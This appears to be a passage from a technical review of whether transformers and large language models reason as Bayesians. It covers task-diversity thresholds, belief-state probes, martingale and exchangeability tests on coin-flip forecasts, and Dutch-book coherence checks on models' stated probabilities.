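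The effect of extra training in this experiment reversed at a task-diversity threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 problems. Below the threshold, training on more sequences per problem made the transformer more like the memorizing predictor, while above it, the same change made the transformer more like the generalizing one, even though the set of training problems was still finite. For a smaller, 4-layer transformer, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096. The threshold roughly doubled when the number of coefficients doubled, even though the space of possible problems grows exponentially.

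Minimizing training loss would produce the memorizing predictor, but above the threshold the transformer had a higher training loss than that predictor, and did better on new problems because of this. Imprecise memory does not seem to explain the result. Raventós and colleagues built a version of the memorizing predictor that blurred each training problem into a cloud of similar ones. Even with the amount of blur that worked best on new problems, this version did worse than the transformer.

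Panwar and colleagues repeated the regression experiment and followed the networks through training. With 128 to 2,048 training problems, the networks first matched the generalizing predictor on new problems and then gradually lost that ability. Wurgaft and colleagues explain both findings by applying Bayes' rule a second time, to the choice between the two predictors. In their account, training shifts probability between them as follows:

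log(P(memorizing) / P(generalizing)) = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − C

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is. C is a penalty for its greater complexity, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. Early in training, the penalty outweighs the advantage in loss, so the simpler, generalizing predictor is more probable. As training continues, the advantage accumulates and can exceed the penalty. More varied training data raise the penalty, because there is more to memorize. The network's forecast is an average of the two predictors' forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. If the memorizing predictor has a probability of 0.25, the forecast in the coin example is 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.475.

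Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on transformers of width 64 that learned to predict balls drawn from urns, solve regression problems or classify items. For each set-up, they fitted three numbers (α, γ and an exponent inside C) to 80% of the combinations of training length and task diversity, and held back the rest as a check. The formula explained 97% of the variation in the regression forecasts on average, and did similarly well on the other tasks. It also predicted that the time before memorization would grow faster than the number of tasks. The formula did not always fit. Many networks trained with a constant learning rate did not memorize completely, and three classification set-ups needed a manual correction to the complexity estimate.

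The formula also led to a disagreement about the threshold. Raventós and colleagues concluded that, with enough task diversity, further training keeps bringing a transformer closer to the generalizing predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues found that such a transformer approached both predictors, but the memorizing one faster. They expect it to switch to the memorizing predictor eventually, though perhaps only after extremely long training.

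Raventós and colleagues call the generalizing behaviour non-Bayesian because it does not use the training tasks as its prior. Wurgaft and colleagues call it Bayesian under a prior that favours simple predictors. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters in practice because someone who knew every task in the training data still would not know which of the two priors a network had learned.

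### Belief states inside the network

Correct forecasts don't show what a network stores. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for the posterior itself inside the network. They trained 4-layer transformers of width 64 on sequences from hidden Markov models. The posterior here is the belief state, which is an ideal observer's probability distribution over the hidden states, given the tokens so far. The residual stream is the list of numbers that a transformer carries for each token, to which each layer adds its results.

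One of their examples is a source that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. If the first token is 1, it was either the fixed 1 or a random digit that happened to be 1, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. The observer therefore gives 2/3 to the random digit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. If the second token is also 1, the fixed 0 is ruled out, so this token must have been the random digit and a 0 is certain to follow. In general, the update is

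new belief = b × T(x) / (sum of the entries of b × T(x))

where b is the old belief, written as a row of probabilities. T(x) is a table that gives, for each pair of states, the probability that the source moves from one to the other while emitting the token x.

A belief over three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state and the centre represents complete uncertainty. Shai and colleagues used a source called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens. The beliefs reached by updating on every possible sequence form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Bayes' rule determines which point in the fractal each sequence leads to.

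To look for this pattern, Shai and colleagues fitted a linear probe to predict the ideal observer's three probabilities from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream. The probe's output reproduced the fractal, even on the 80% of the data left out of the fit. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the output collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the pattern was not an artefact of the probe's flexibility.

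With Mess3, different beliefs lead to different next-token forecasts, so a network could pass this test by storing only those forecasts. In the repeating example, however, different beliefs can lead to the same next-token forecast. After either "01" or "10", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the token after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a 25% chance of being 0 in the second. A good predictor has to distinguish the two cases to forecast that later token.

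Shai and colleagues therefore tried a source that emits two random bits and then a third that shows whether they differ. This source has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token forecast. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), and matched distances between next-token forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31). The probe needed activations from all layers together because no single layer contained the full pattern.

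These results show that the information is present in a simple, linear form, but not that the network updates it by Bayes' rule, which Shai and colleagues say they did not test directly. The linear form isn't inevitable, since someone has hand-built a transformer that solves the three-bit task without it. Bayes' rule, as written above, processes one token at a time, whereas attention combines information from all the earlier tokens at once. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention as moving information around the space of beliefs to build up the final pattern.

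Jerpelea (2026) used a more realistic source in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*. Jerpelea generated 400,000 short documents with the language model Gemma-2-2B, adding one of eight artificial signals to its activations at each token. The signals were arranged in a ring, and at each token the active signal had a 5% chance of switching to a neighbour. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on the text alone. An observer with access to Gemma and the signals' rules can calculate the exact posterior over which signal is active.

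A probe of the new transformer explained 49% of the variation in this posterior. The probe's top choice was the active signal 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing. But a probe of a control transformer, trained on text in which the active signal could move to any of the other seven, explained 41% of the variation. Most of the fit therefore comes from recognizing a signal in the text. Only the other 8 percentage points are evidence that the new transformer had learned how the signals move. As expected, this advantage was absent before the first move in each document.

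### From small models to large ones

These experiments show that transformers can carry out Bayesian inference, and can learn it from ordinary training, when the source is simple and the training data plentiful. This answers one objection to the prediction claim. Feder and Urbanke's transformers made near-ideal predictions on some sources with 0.5 to 3.5 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model has. Web text also differs from these sources in that nobody has a good way to count its tasks, so we can't use the task-diversity threshold to predict which prior a language model will learn.

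Shai and colleagues point out that an exact belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than a residual stream has. A large model would have to compress it, and their theory does not yet specify what would be lost. The model could store a separate belief about each hidden variable. A joint belief about two variables with eight values each takes 63 numbers, while two separate beliefs take 14 but lose any information about how the variables are related. Jerpelea describes a 2026 follow-up by Shai's group in which small transformers did keep separate beliefs when several hidden processes generated the data.

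There is still little direct evidence from large models. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the activations of Gemma-2-9B for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents, and selected 13 candidates. Such a shape can appear without encoding a belief, so Levinson tested whether a point's position in it carried predictive information beyond that of any single feature. Three candidates clearly passed for points near the corners, and four did for points in the interior. Levinson calls these results preliminary. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) instead gives pretrained models sequences from a known hidden Markov model, so the models' activations can be compared with the correct belief. It uses shuffled beliefs as a control, as Shai and colleagues do.

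Panwar and colleagues found that the order of the examples made no difference to their regression transformers, as Bayes' rule requires for that task. But they note that order significantly influences the output of large language models, and they leave open how strongly the Bayesian account holds for those models.

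## Do general-purpose models treat repeated observations as a Bayesian would?

A general-purpose model's prior is unknown, but researchers can still test the model for properties that a Bayesian must have under any prior. The simplest setting is repeated observation, such as many flips of one coin or the results of similar patients in a trial. The order of these observations carries no information, which strongly limits how a Bayesian can respond to them.

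### Exchangeability and the martingale property

Observations are exchangeable if their order does not affect their joint probability. By de Finetti's theorem, anyone who treats an endless series of coin flips as exchangeable must forecast as if the coin had a fixed but unknown bias, meaning the share of heads the series would approach in the long run. This holds even if the forecaster has no concept of bias.

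The theorem is about the forecaster's probabilities, not the coin's behaviour. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) therefore applies it to a transformer only if the transformer's own distribution over sequences is exchangeable. A model can fail this condition even when its input data are exchangeable.

Checking every ordering is laborious, since even ten flips with five heads can come in 252 orders. The martingale property is easier to test and follows from exchangeability. It requires the present forecast to equal the average of the forecasts that might come next. After heads, heads, tails, the two-coin Bayesian forecasts heads at 0.635. Another head would raise the forecast to 0.72 and a tail would lower it to 0.48. The Bayesian expects the head with probability 0.635 and the tail with probability 0.365, so the average is

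0.635 × 0.722 + 0.365 × 0.484 = 0.635

Imagining a flip provides no information about the coin, so it should not change the forecast on average.

A forecaster can have the martingale property without being exchangeable. Suppose someone whose forecast is 0.635 moves it a tenth of the way towards each new result, to 0.67 after a head or 0.57 after a tail. The weighted average is again 0.635, but the order of the flips matters because recent ones count for more. A model that passes a martingale test therefore isn't necessarily Bayesian, though failing one does rule out an exchangeable Bayesian.

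### Letting a model continue the data

Falck and colleagues built the first such test for large language models. They gave a model a list of observations, had it generate more, and repeated this many times. Their first statistic compares the average of the next generated observation with the averages of later ones, which should all be the same if the model is Bayesian. The second tests whether a generated outcome affects the one immediately after it more than later ones. It shouldn't for a Bayesian predicting coin flips, because one more head is equally good evidence about every later flip.

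Falck and colleagues used three kinds of data: sequences of zeros and ones, like coin flips; numbers drawn from a bell curve; and short text records of patients. Half of the patients had a symptom, and 70% of those with the symptom had a disease, compared with 30% of the others. For comparison, they ran a Bayesian model through the same procedure and recorded the range of its statistics.

| Data | Observed | Generated | Result |
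|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros and ones | 50 | 25 | Mostly within the Bayesian range, except for GPT-4 |
| Zeros and ones | 50 | 100 | More frequent departures |
| Bell curve centred on −1 | 100 | 50 | Clear departures for every model except GPT-3.5 |
| Patients | 80 | 40 | Departures for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

GPT-3.5 also differed from the Bayesian reference on the bell-curve data in other settings. An unusual prior is unlikely to explain these failures. In the coin test, replacing the reference model's uniform prior with one equivalent to ten extra tails changed its range by only about 0.0001. With fifty or more observations, the data outweigh any reasonable prior.

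Failures on long continuations are weaker evidence against Bayesian behaviour than failures on short ones. Falck and colleagues point out that a model might have a small chance of going wrong at each step, which would add up over a long continuation. If the chance were 1%, a model would go wrong at least once in 22% of continuations of 25 flips and 63% of continuations of 100. Such a model would approximate a Bayesian well but break down when run for too long. The failures on short continuations of the bell-curve and patient data are harder to explain this way.

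Unlike a single forecast, sampled continuations also show how uncertain a model is. Someone who is certain that a coin lands heads 63.5% of the time gives the same forecast for the next flip as the two-coin Bayesian. If both imagine another hundred flips, the first person will get about 64 heads every time, while the Bayesian will get about 80 heads in two-thirds of the continuations and about 30 in the rest. The spread across continuations should narrow as real observations accumulate. Falck and colleagues made each continuation half as long as the observed record, so the spread should roughly halve whenever the number of observations quadruples.

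The spread narrowed too slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and in GPT-3.5 it was also too narrow when there was little data. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral-7B came closer to the correct rate but did not match it. Falck and colleagues suggest that post-training may be why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on the coin test.

All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and none of them reasoned before answering. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) still relies on the result to argue that social scientists should not treat language models as probabilistic agents.

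### Answering one question many times

*From Drift to Coherence* applies the martingale test to multiple-choice questions, which are closer to what people ask chatbots than continuing a list of coin flips. An experimenter can read the exact token probability of each option. A post-trained model is prompted to answer the same question repeatedly, one letter per line, with its earlier answers in view. On a question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the average probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B drifted over the first five or so answers and then settled.

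The paper offers two remedies. The first is to ask the question in the ordinary way several times and put these "seed" answers into the prompt, which reduces the early drift. The second is to fine-tune the model so that its early forecasts match those it would make a few answers later. This requires no correct answers, because the training target comes from the model's own later distribution. Training on CommonsenseQA questions reduced drift on that benchmark and two others, for both Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B.

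*From Drift to Coherence* interprets the settled probabilities as the model's true belief, which it fails to express at first. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B makes this doubtful:

| How the answer was obtained | CommonsenseQA | AI2-ARC | TinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked once | 78.0% | 80.5% | 61.2% |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 50.0% | 62.6% | 46.0% |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78.0% | 80.7% | 61.2% |
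| After training, five seeds | 77.0% | 80.5% | 62.2% |

Without seeds, the model's accuracy fell by 15 to 28 percentage points when it answered repeatedly. A simple explanation is that the instruction to keep answering and the growing list of letters change the task. If the settled state were instead the model's real belief, it would be odd for that belief to be so much less accurate than its first answer.

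A model can also easily produce steady averages without holding a sensible belief. If it picked its first answer at random and then repeated it forever, it would satisfy the martingale property exactly. With five seeds, the training brought confidence closer to accuracy than asking once did on all three benchmarks, but with one seed the match became worse on AI2-ARC. *From Drift to Coherence* concludes that the martingale property is necessary for valid Bayesian inference but does not guarantee calibration.

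### How much does each flip count?

The martingale tests can reveal a fault without showing whether it lies in the prior or in the updating. Gupta and colleagues tried to separate the two by reading the token probabilities of "heads" and "tails". Before seeing any flips, every model they tested favoured heads. A base model gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% whatever bias the prompt described. Post-trained models followed the stated bias somewhat better, particularly when told that the coin always or never landed heads.

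Actual coin flips had much more effect. Including three in the prompt considerably improved Llama-3.1-8B's forecasts, although even a hundred did not remove the error completely. Among the Pythia base models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the largest often used the flips less well than the smaller ones.

To study the updating itself, Gupta and colleagues showed models a sequence of 100 flips with a 75% chance of heads in the first half and a 25% chance in the second. They compared the forecasts with a Bayesian that gradually forgets. After each flip, it updates its counts as follows:

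heads ← γ × heads + (1 if the flip is heads, otherwise 0)

tails ← γ × tails + (1 if the flip is tails, otherwise 0)

The forecast is the share of heads in the two counts. When γ is 1, nothing is forgotten and the forecast follows the ordinary Bayesian rule. The best-fitting γ for the Llama-3.1-8B base model was 0.88, so after a long sequence the latest flip determined about 12% of the forecast. For the post-trained version, γ was 0.47 and the latest flip determined 53%. Post-training also lowered γ for Gemma-2-2B but raised it for Mistral-7B, so these three pairs of models do not establish a general effect of post-training.

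Gupta and colleagues conclude that most of the error comes from bad priors and that the updating is broadly Bayesian. This is fair for a model with a γ of 0.88 but generous for the base model OLMoE, whose γ of 0.33 puts about 89% of the weight on the last two flips. But the coin in this experiment did change halfway through, and a Bayesian who allowed for that possibility would also discount old flips. Discounting old flips would not explain the failures that Falck and colleagues found, because a forecaster that follows the two formulas above has the martingale property for any value of γ.

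*BayesBench* kept the coin's bias fixed for 100 flips and tested seven post-trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The smaller models' forecasts tended to stay too close to 0.5. The larger models distinguished the coins more clearly but often overshot, giving forecasts near 0 or 1 when the Bayesian answer was much closer to 0.5. The prompt asked the models to predict the next flip, so part of the overshoot may come from post-training that rewards the single best answer. In the earlier example, such a reward moved a forecast from 0.635 to 0.96. The smaller models could also give visibly different forecasts when the same flips arrived one per message instead of all in one prompt.

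A model may make a correct forecast but misjudge how much evidence supports it. Under a uniform prior, one head in two flips and twenty heads in forty both give a forecast of 0.5, but one more head should raise the first forecast to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in nine open-weight, post-trained models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They presented 64 flips either as a list of outcomes or as total counts, added 16 new flips, and compared how strongly the answer depended on the old and new proportions of heads. If the old proportion mattered twice as much as the new one, the old evidence counted as 32 flips, twice the 16 new ones. A Bayesian who assumes the coin's bias is fixed should count it as 64 flips in either format.

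When the models stated an estimate without reasoning first, they gave 64 flips the weight of between 20 and 53 flips when shown a record, and between 9 and 151 when shown a summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. The wording of the question also mattered. Qwen3.5-397B gave a summary of 64 flips the weight of 9 flips when the question asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses, and 25 when it asked for the probability of heads on the next toss. In three models, next-outcome probabilities responded to 16 new flips on a separate line but barely changed when the same flips continued the line of the original record.

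It is hard to think of a prior that explains why a summary should count for several times as much as the record it summarizes, though a peculiar one could explain why a model gives old flips too little weight. Li and colleagues propose that these models estimate the weight of their evidence afresh from the text each time, rather than keeping a running count. Their results with reasoning support this. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, even if they had miscounted. The 64 flips then counted as 58 to 67 flips, both as a summary and as a full record.

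Li and colleagues also tested three proprietary models using only their replies. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the summary and the record each a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record. Claude Opus 5.5 has a reasoning step that users cannot switch off, so its result may show the same benefit of writing out the counts. The experiments cover only counts and outcomes of a coin, so they don't show how much models update on evidence described in words.

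### What order effects cost

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) defend the Bayesian account against the martingale tests. Their claims have changed between versions. In the latest version, they concede that language models are not exactly exchangeable, but argue that violations of exchangeability should be measured by how much log loss they add over a sequence, since log loss is how one scores a predictor.

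Chlon and colleagues prove that the average extra loss from using a single order always equals the extra loss of the averaged forecast plus a penalty for not averaging. Suppose the right forecast is 0.635, and a model gives 0.55 when the flips arrive in one order and 0.72 when they arrive in another. The average of the two forecasts is right, so a user who averaged them would have no extra loss. A user who picked one order at random would have an extra loss of 0.023 bits per flip on average (one bit is 0.69 nats, and nats are the unit used earlier for log loss). A model could therefore be Bayesian "in expectation", meaning that its forecasts are right when averaged over orders, even if the forecast from each order is wrong.

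They measured the loss in two post-trained models after 256 observations, using token probabilities mixed with 1% of a uniform distribution to prevent extreme penalties:

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes | 0.020 bits | 0.011 bits |
| Four outcomes | 0.039 bits | 0.022 bits |

After averaging over orders, the two-outcome gap was only 0.0022 bits for the smaller model and 0.0010 for the larger, which suggests that most of the loss came from the order. (Chlon and colleagues calculated these last figures with the KL divergence in the other direction, but this makes little difference when two forecasts are so close.)

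The 0.020-bit gap is small compared with the one bit of uncertainty in a fair coin flip, but large compared with the roughly 0.003 bits per flip that a Bayesian loses after 256 flips from not knowing the coin's exact bias. Adding the two gives the 7B model a total loss of about 0.023 bits, which is what a Bayesian would lose after roughly 30 flips. The 14B model's loss corresponds to about 50 flips. By this rough estimate, the models fail to use most of the evidence in a long sequence, which is consistent with the low weights that Li and colleagues found for records.

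Chlon and colleagues trace the order effects to positional encoding, which tells a transformer each token's position. They reset the positions within each example in Qwen2.5-7B, so the model could no longer use them to tell which example came first. The variation between orders fell about 21-fold, but the forecasts became slightly worse. On a control task where the first example determined the answer, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66. They also trained small transformers from scratch. Only those without positional encoding were completely unaffected by order, which was inevitable because they had been designed to be so without the encoding.

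Removing the encoding is not a general solution, because the network that Müller and colleagues trained without position information could not tell one head from ten heads. A model can instead learn when to disregard order. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) shuffled the earlier trials in the prompt 50 times to test models fine-tuned to predict people's choices. The predictions hardly changed in a task where people picked the odd one out from unrelated sets of three, but they did change, as they should, in a task where each offer depended on the person's previous answer.

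The two sides mostly agree on the facts but disagree about what "Bayesian" requires. Chlon and colleagues accept that models violate exchangeability, and Falck and colleagues found that several models nearly satisfied the martingale property on short coin sequences. If being Bayesian requires the exact posterior predictive for exchangeable data, the models tested so far are not Bayesian when they answer without reasoning. If it requires only forecasts with a loss close to a Bayesian's, some of them qualify on simple sequences. Models don't always do well by this looser standard, though. When Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B pieces of evidence for factual questions in different orders, using one order instead of averaging over them raised the loss by 0.10 nats per token, about ten times the increase for Llama-3.1-8B.

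The appropriate standard depends on the use. Someone who only needs to forecast the next observation can reasonably judge a model by its log loss. In the clinical trial that Falck and colleagues describe, a good forecast of the next observation is not enough, because the decision to stop early depends on how much the remaining patients' results could still change the conclusion.

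## Do the probabilities a model states obey the rules of probability?

Tests of coherence compare a model's answers with each other, so they work even when nobody knows the correct probability. An experimenter can calculate the correct forecast for coin flips and compare a model's forecast with it, but this isn't possible for most questions people ask a chatbot. For example, nobody can say exactly what probability a model should give to a recession next year. Still, if it gives a recession 40%, it should give "no recession" 60%.

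### A pair of bets

Filbry and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, how likely a Democrat was to win the 2028 US presidential election. In a separate chat, they asked how likely it was that the winner would not be a Democrat. The model answered 50% and 55%. Suppose it treats these numbers as fair prices, so it will buy or sell a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if a Democrat wins, and one for 55 cents that pays $1 if anyone else does. A bettor sells it both tickets for $1.05. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the model gets $1 back and loses 5 cents whoever wins. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book. If the two answers had added up to less than 100%, the bettor could have made a sure profit by buying both tickets from the model.

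*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) explains another of de Finetti's theorems, that a Dutch book against a finite set of probabilities exists exactly when no single probability distribution agrees with all of them. A Dutch book therefore proves that the probabilities are inconsistent. It doesn't show which of the two answers is wrong, or that whoever gave them will lose money, since a chatbot places no bets and a person who noticed the trap could refuse the second ticket. A forecaster can also be coherent, and so avoid Dutch books, but still be inaccurate, like the model that treated every coin as coin A.

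Another argument for coherence doesn't involve bets. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) cites a proof that for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better whatever happens. For example, the Brier score penalizes each probability by the square of its distance from the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if not). Changing Gemini's answers from 50% and 55% to 47.5% and 52.5% would lower the total penalty from 0.5525 to 0.55125 if a Democrat wins, and from 0.4525 to 0.45125 if not. The improvement is tiny because the original answers add up to only slightly more than 100%.

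### Four checks

Filbry and colleagues tested three rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke all of them when each question had its own chat:

| Check | Rule | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | An event and its opposite add up to 1 | China will, or will not, blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 | 35%, 88% |
| Monotonicity | A narrower event is never more probable than a broader one that contains it | Nvidia's share price will close below $150, or below $140, on some day in 2026 | 80%, 90% |
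| Equivalent wordings | One event has one probability | An India–Pakistan conflict will cause at least 1,000 deaths, or a four-figure death toll, before 2027 | 3%, 10% |

Each of these pairs allows a Dutch book. In the Nvidia example, the bettor sells the model the $140 ticket for 90 cents and buys the $150 ticket from it for 80 cents. If the price falls below $140, both tickets pay and cancel out. If it falls below $150 but not below $140, the bettor collects an extra dollar. The bettor makes at least 10 cents in every case.

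The fourth check is the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

where z runs over possibilities of which exactly one is true. The two-coin forecast of 0.635 was an application of this law, with the two coins as the possibilities. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gives models a harder case. Several news sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close, and the prompt lists how often some of them have been right before. From this information, the probability that one of them, the Gazette, is a careful source works out at 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asks a model for each of these quantities in a separate call, then compares its direct answer about the plant with the total implied by its other answers.

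### Errors that resemble people's

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models with methods from research on human judgment. They took 24 pairs of events, such as a rainy day and a cold day in England, and asked for the probability of each event and of various combinations. The models stated a number without reasoning first. Zhu and Griffiths then combined the answers into expressions that should equal zero, including these two:

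P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B)

When people answer such questions, the four-term expression averages about zero, while the three-term one is clearly positive. All four models showed the same pattern. The error grew with the number of probabilities an expression adds minus the number it subtracts. The larger model in each family made smaller errors, but none was fully coherent.

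Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation in which the incoherent answers come from coherent beliefs. Suppose a person judges a probability p by imagining N cases and counting how often the event happens, then allows for the smallness of this sample by adding β imaginary cases on each side. The average judgment is then

N/(N + 2β) × p + β/(N + 2β)

With eight imagined cases and β = 1, this is 0.8p + 0.1. In the four-term expression, the extra 0.1s cancel. In the three-term expression, two are added and one is subtracted, so the result is 0.1 instead of zero. By handling a small sample as a Bayesian would, the person has stated probabilities that allow a Dutch book.

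The data support this account only weakly. Zhu and Griffiths concede that a rival theory, in which random noise corrupts the imagined cases, fits the models' answers about as well. Answering 0.5 to every question would also produce errors in the same direction.

### One conversation or several

Filbry and colleagues took their questions from ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and built ten scenarios for each of the three rules in the table. Besides Gemini 2.5 Pro, they tested Gemma-4-31B, another reasoning model, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a post-trained model that doesn't reason before answering. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the stated probabilities broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions one after another in a single chat, all three models broke the rules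 much less often. Gemini's probabilities broke a rule in three of the 30 scenarios, and Gemma's in one.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but don't keep a common set of beliefs from one chat to the next. Each new chat starts with the same weights but none of the earlier answers, so the model has to form its estimate again.

Consistency within one chat is fairly easy to achieve, though. A model that has just written 0.35 has that number in its context, so it can answer 0.65 for the opposite event or repeat 0.35 for a reworded question. This shows that it can apply the rule, but the 0.35 may still have been arbitrary.

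The failure rate in separate chats is also somewhat inflated, because Filbry and colleagues counted every gap as a violation, however small. Suppose a model is undecided about an event and answers 45%, 50% or 55% at random, both for the event and for its opposite. The two answers will add up to exactly 100% only a third of the time, so its violation rate would be 67%. Some of the wordings treated as equivalent also differ in meaning. For example, a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's answers of 70% for "block" and 60% for "strike down" are reasonable. But random variation of a few points cannot explain answers like 35% and 88% for Taiwan.

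Andrews and Sarkar measured the size of the contradictions by calculating the largest profit a bettor could make from all the relations between a model's forecasts at once. The closest earlier work, Paleka and colleagues' *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), checked selected relations and scored violations by the profit they offered a bettor. Andrews and Sarkar showed 15 models a stock's last 60 daily returns and divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges. Alone or combined, these ranges give 14 events, such as "below average volatility in either direction", and the models were asked about each event in a separate query.

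On a total stake of $1, the guaranteed profit averaged 0.2 cents against GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. A profit of 20 cents means that at least one of the model's answers would have to move by 20 percentage points for the answers to become coherent. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, although the more coherent models were generally more accurate.

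Further experiments with GPT-OSS-120B support Filbry and colleagues' conclusion. The contradictions almost disappeared when one query listed all 14 events. Asking about an event and its opposite together also reduced them, but pairing less closely related events made them worse. In all five runs, 95% of the answers were identical, so randomness was not the main cause of the contradictions.

Irrelevant remarks from the user sometimes increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. One of the most damaging was "my gut says the probability is around 70%", probably because it pulls every answer towards 70%, and an event and its opposite cannot both be that probable. Even a mention of the user's morning coffee made the forecasts less coherent.

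### When the evidence is in the prompt

The lack of a persistent belief state does not by itself explain why models contradict themselves across separate calls. Potash found two models that mostly avoid contradicting themselves, even though they too carry nothing over between calls. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the totals implied by its other answers by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Every prompt contained the same records, so a model could reach matching numbers by working them out afresh each time.

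The other five models that Potash tested were less consistent. To distinguish unstable answers from lasting contradictions, Potash asked some questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had gaps of the same average size. GLM's gaps scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging its answers across wordings would remove most of the gap. Gemini's gaps largely persisted, as did those of DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5.

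All seven models were almost perfectly coherent on simple calculations when the prompt stated every probability. The gaps were widest when the prompt used words such as "usually" and the claim was true only if several linked statements were true. Longer reasoning did not help. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the least, at 400 to 500 tokens per answer, while DeepSeek wrote about 16,900.

Coherence seems harder when a model has to supply the numbers from memory. *Same Place, Different Answer* (2026) reports that models' population estimates for small census areas did not add up to their own estimates for the larger areas containing them, and that the gaps were too large for random variation to explain. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the models with this problem. The estimates were of populations rather than probabilities, but in both cases the parts must add up to the whole.

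*Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* (2026) applies the law of total probability to groups of people. Suppose half of a population is under 50, and a model estimates that 40% of the younger half and 60% of the older half would agree with some statement. Its estimate for the whole population should then be 50%. The study divided populations into finer and finer groups and found widespread violations of this law in leading models. When the models played members of the population, combining their estimates for small groups often matched real human data better than their direct estimates did. Apparently, the models had information about the groups that they didn't use when asked about the whole population.

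In Potash's test, the built-up total was closer to the truth than the direct answer on only 39% to 49% of questions, depending on the model. Contradictions were still a useful warning sign, because in every model, direct answers that clearly disagreed with the model's other answers had two to five times the average error of those that agreed.

### Different readings, different errors

The results so far come from stated answers. Li, He and Li also read token probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning switched off, and compared both readings with Jev, a commercial model from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text. Each of their 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. They asked whether each label was correct and, separately, whether it was not, which gave 480 pairs of answers:

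| Model and reading | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average sum | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, token probability | 0.293 | 0.74 | 196 pairs | 4 pairs |
| Qwen, stated probability | 0.122 | 1.05 | 10 pairs | 47 pairs |
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 | 1 pair | 31 pairs |

The two readings of Qwen erred in opposite directions even though they came from the same network, so a good part of the incoherence depends on how the experimenter reads the belief. Qwen's token probabilities averaged 0.11 for "the label is entailment" (meaning that one sentence follows from another) and 0.42 for "the label is not entailment", which add up to 0.53 instead of 1. Jev's errors were smaller, but random variation between its repeated answers doesn't fully explain them, since it would account for an average distance of only 0.013.

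Language models' errors also resemble human errors less consistently than results from older models suggested. When people judge the probabilities of three or more alternatives separately, the total tends to exceed 1. Jev's probabilities for the three labels did too, with an average total of 1.14, but Qwen's token probabilities added up to only 0.71.

A model can pass all of these checks without knowing anything. Li, He and Li note that a model that answered 1/3 to every "is it this label?" and 2/3 to every "is it not?" would be perfectly coherent but tell the user nothing about the item. Extreme answers can also be coherent but uninformative. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) attributes part of the apparent rise in coherence with model size to larger models' more confident but degenerate answers. In the same paper, when software adjusted a model's answers to make them coherent, accuracy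 rose from 53% to 61% on pairs of opposite statements but fell from 50% to 47% on pairs of paraphrases.

### Can a system that samples its answers be rational?

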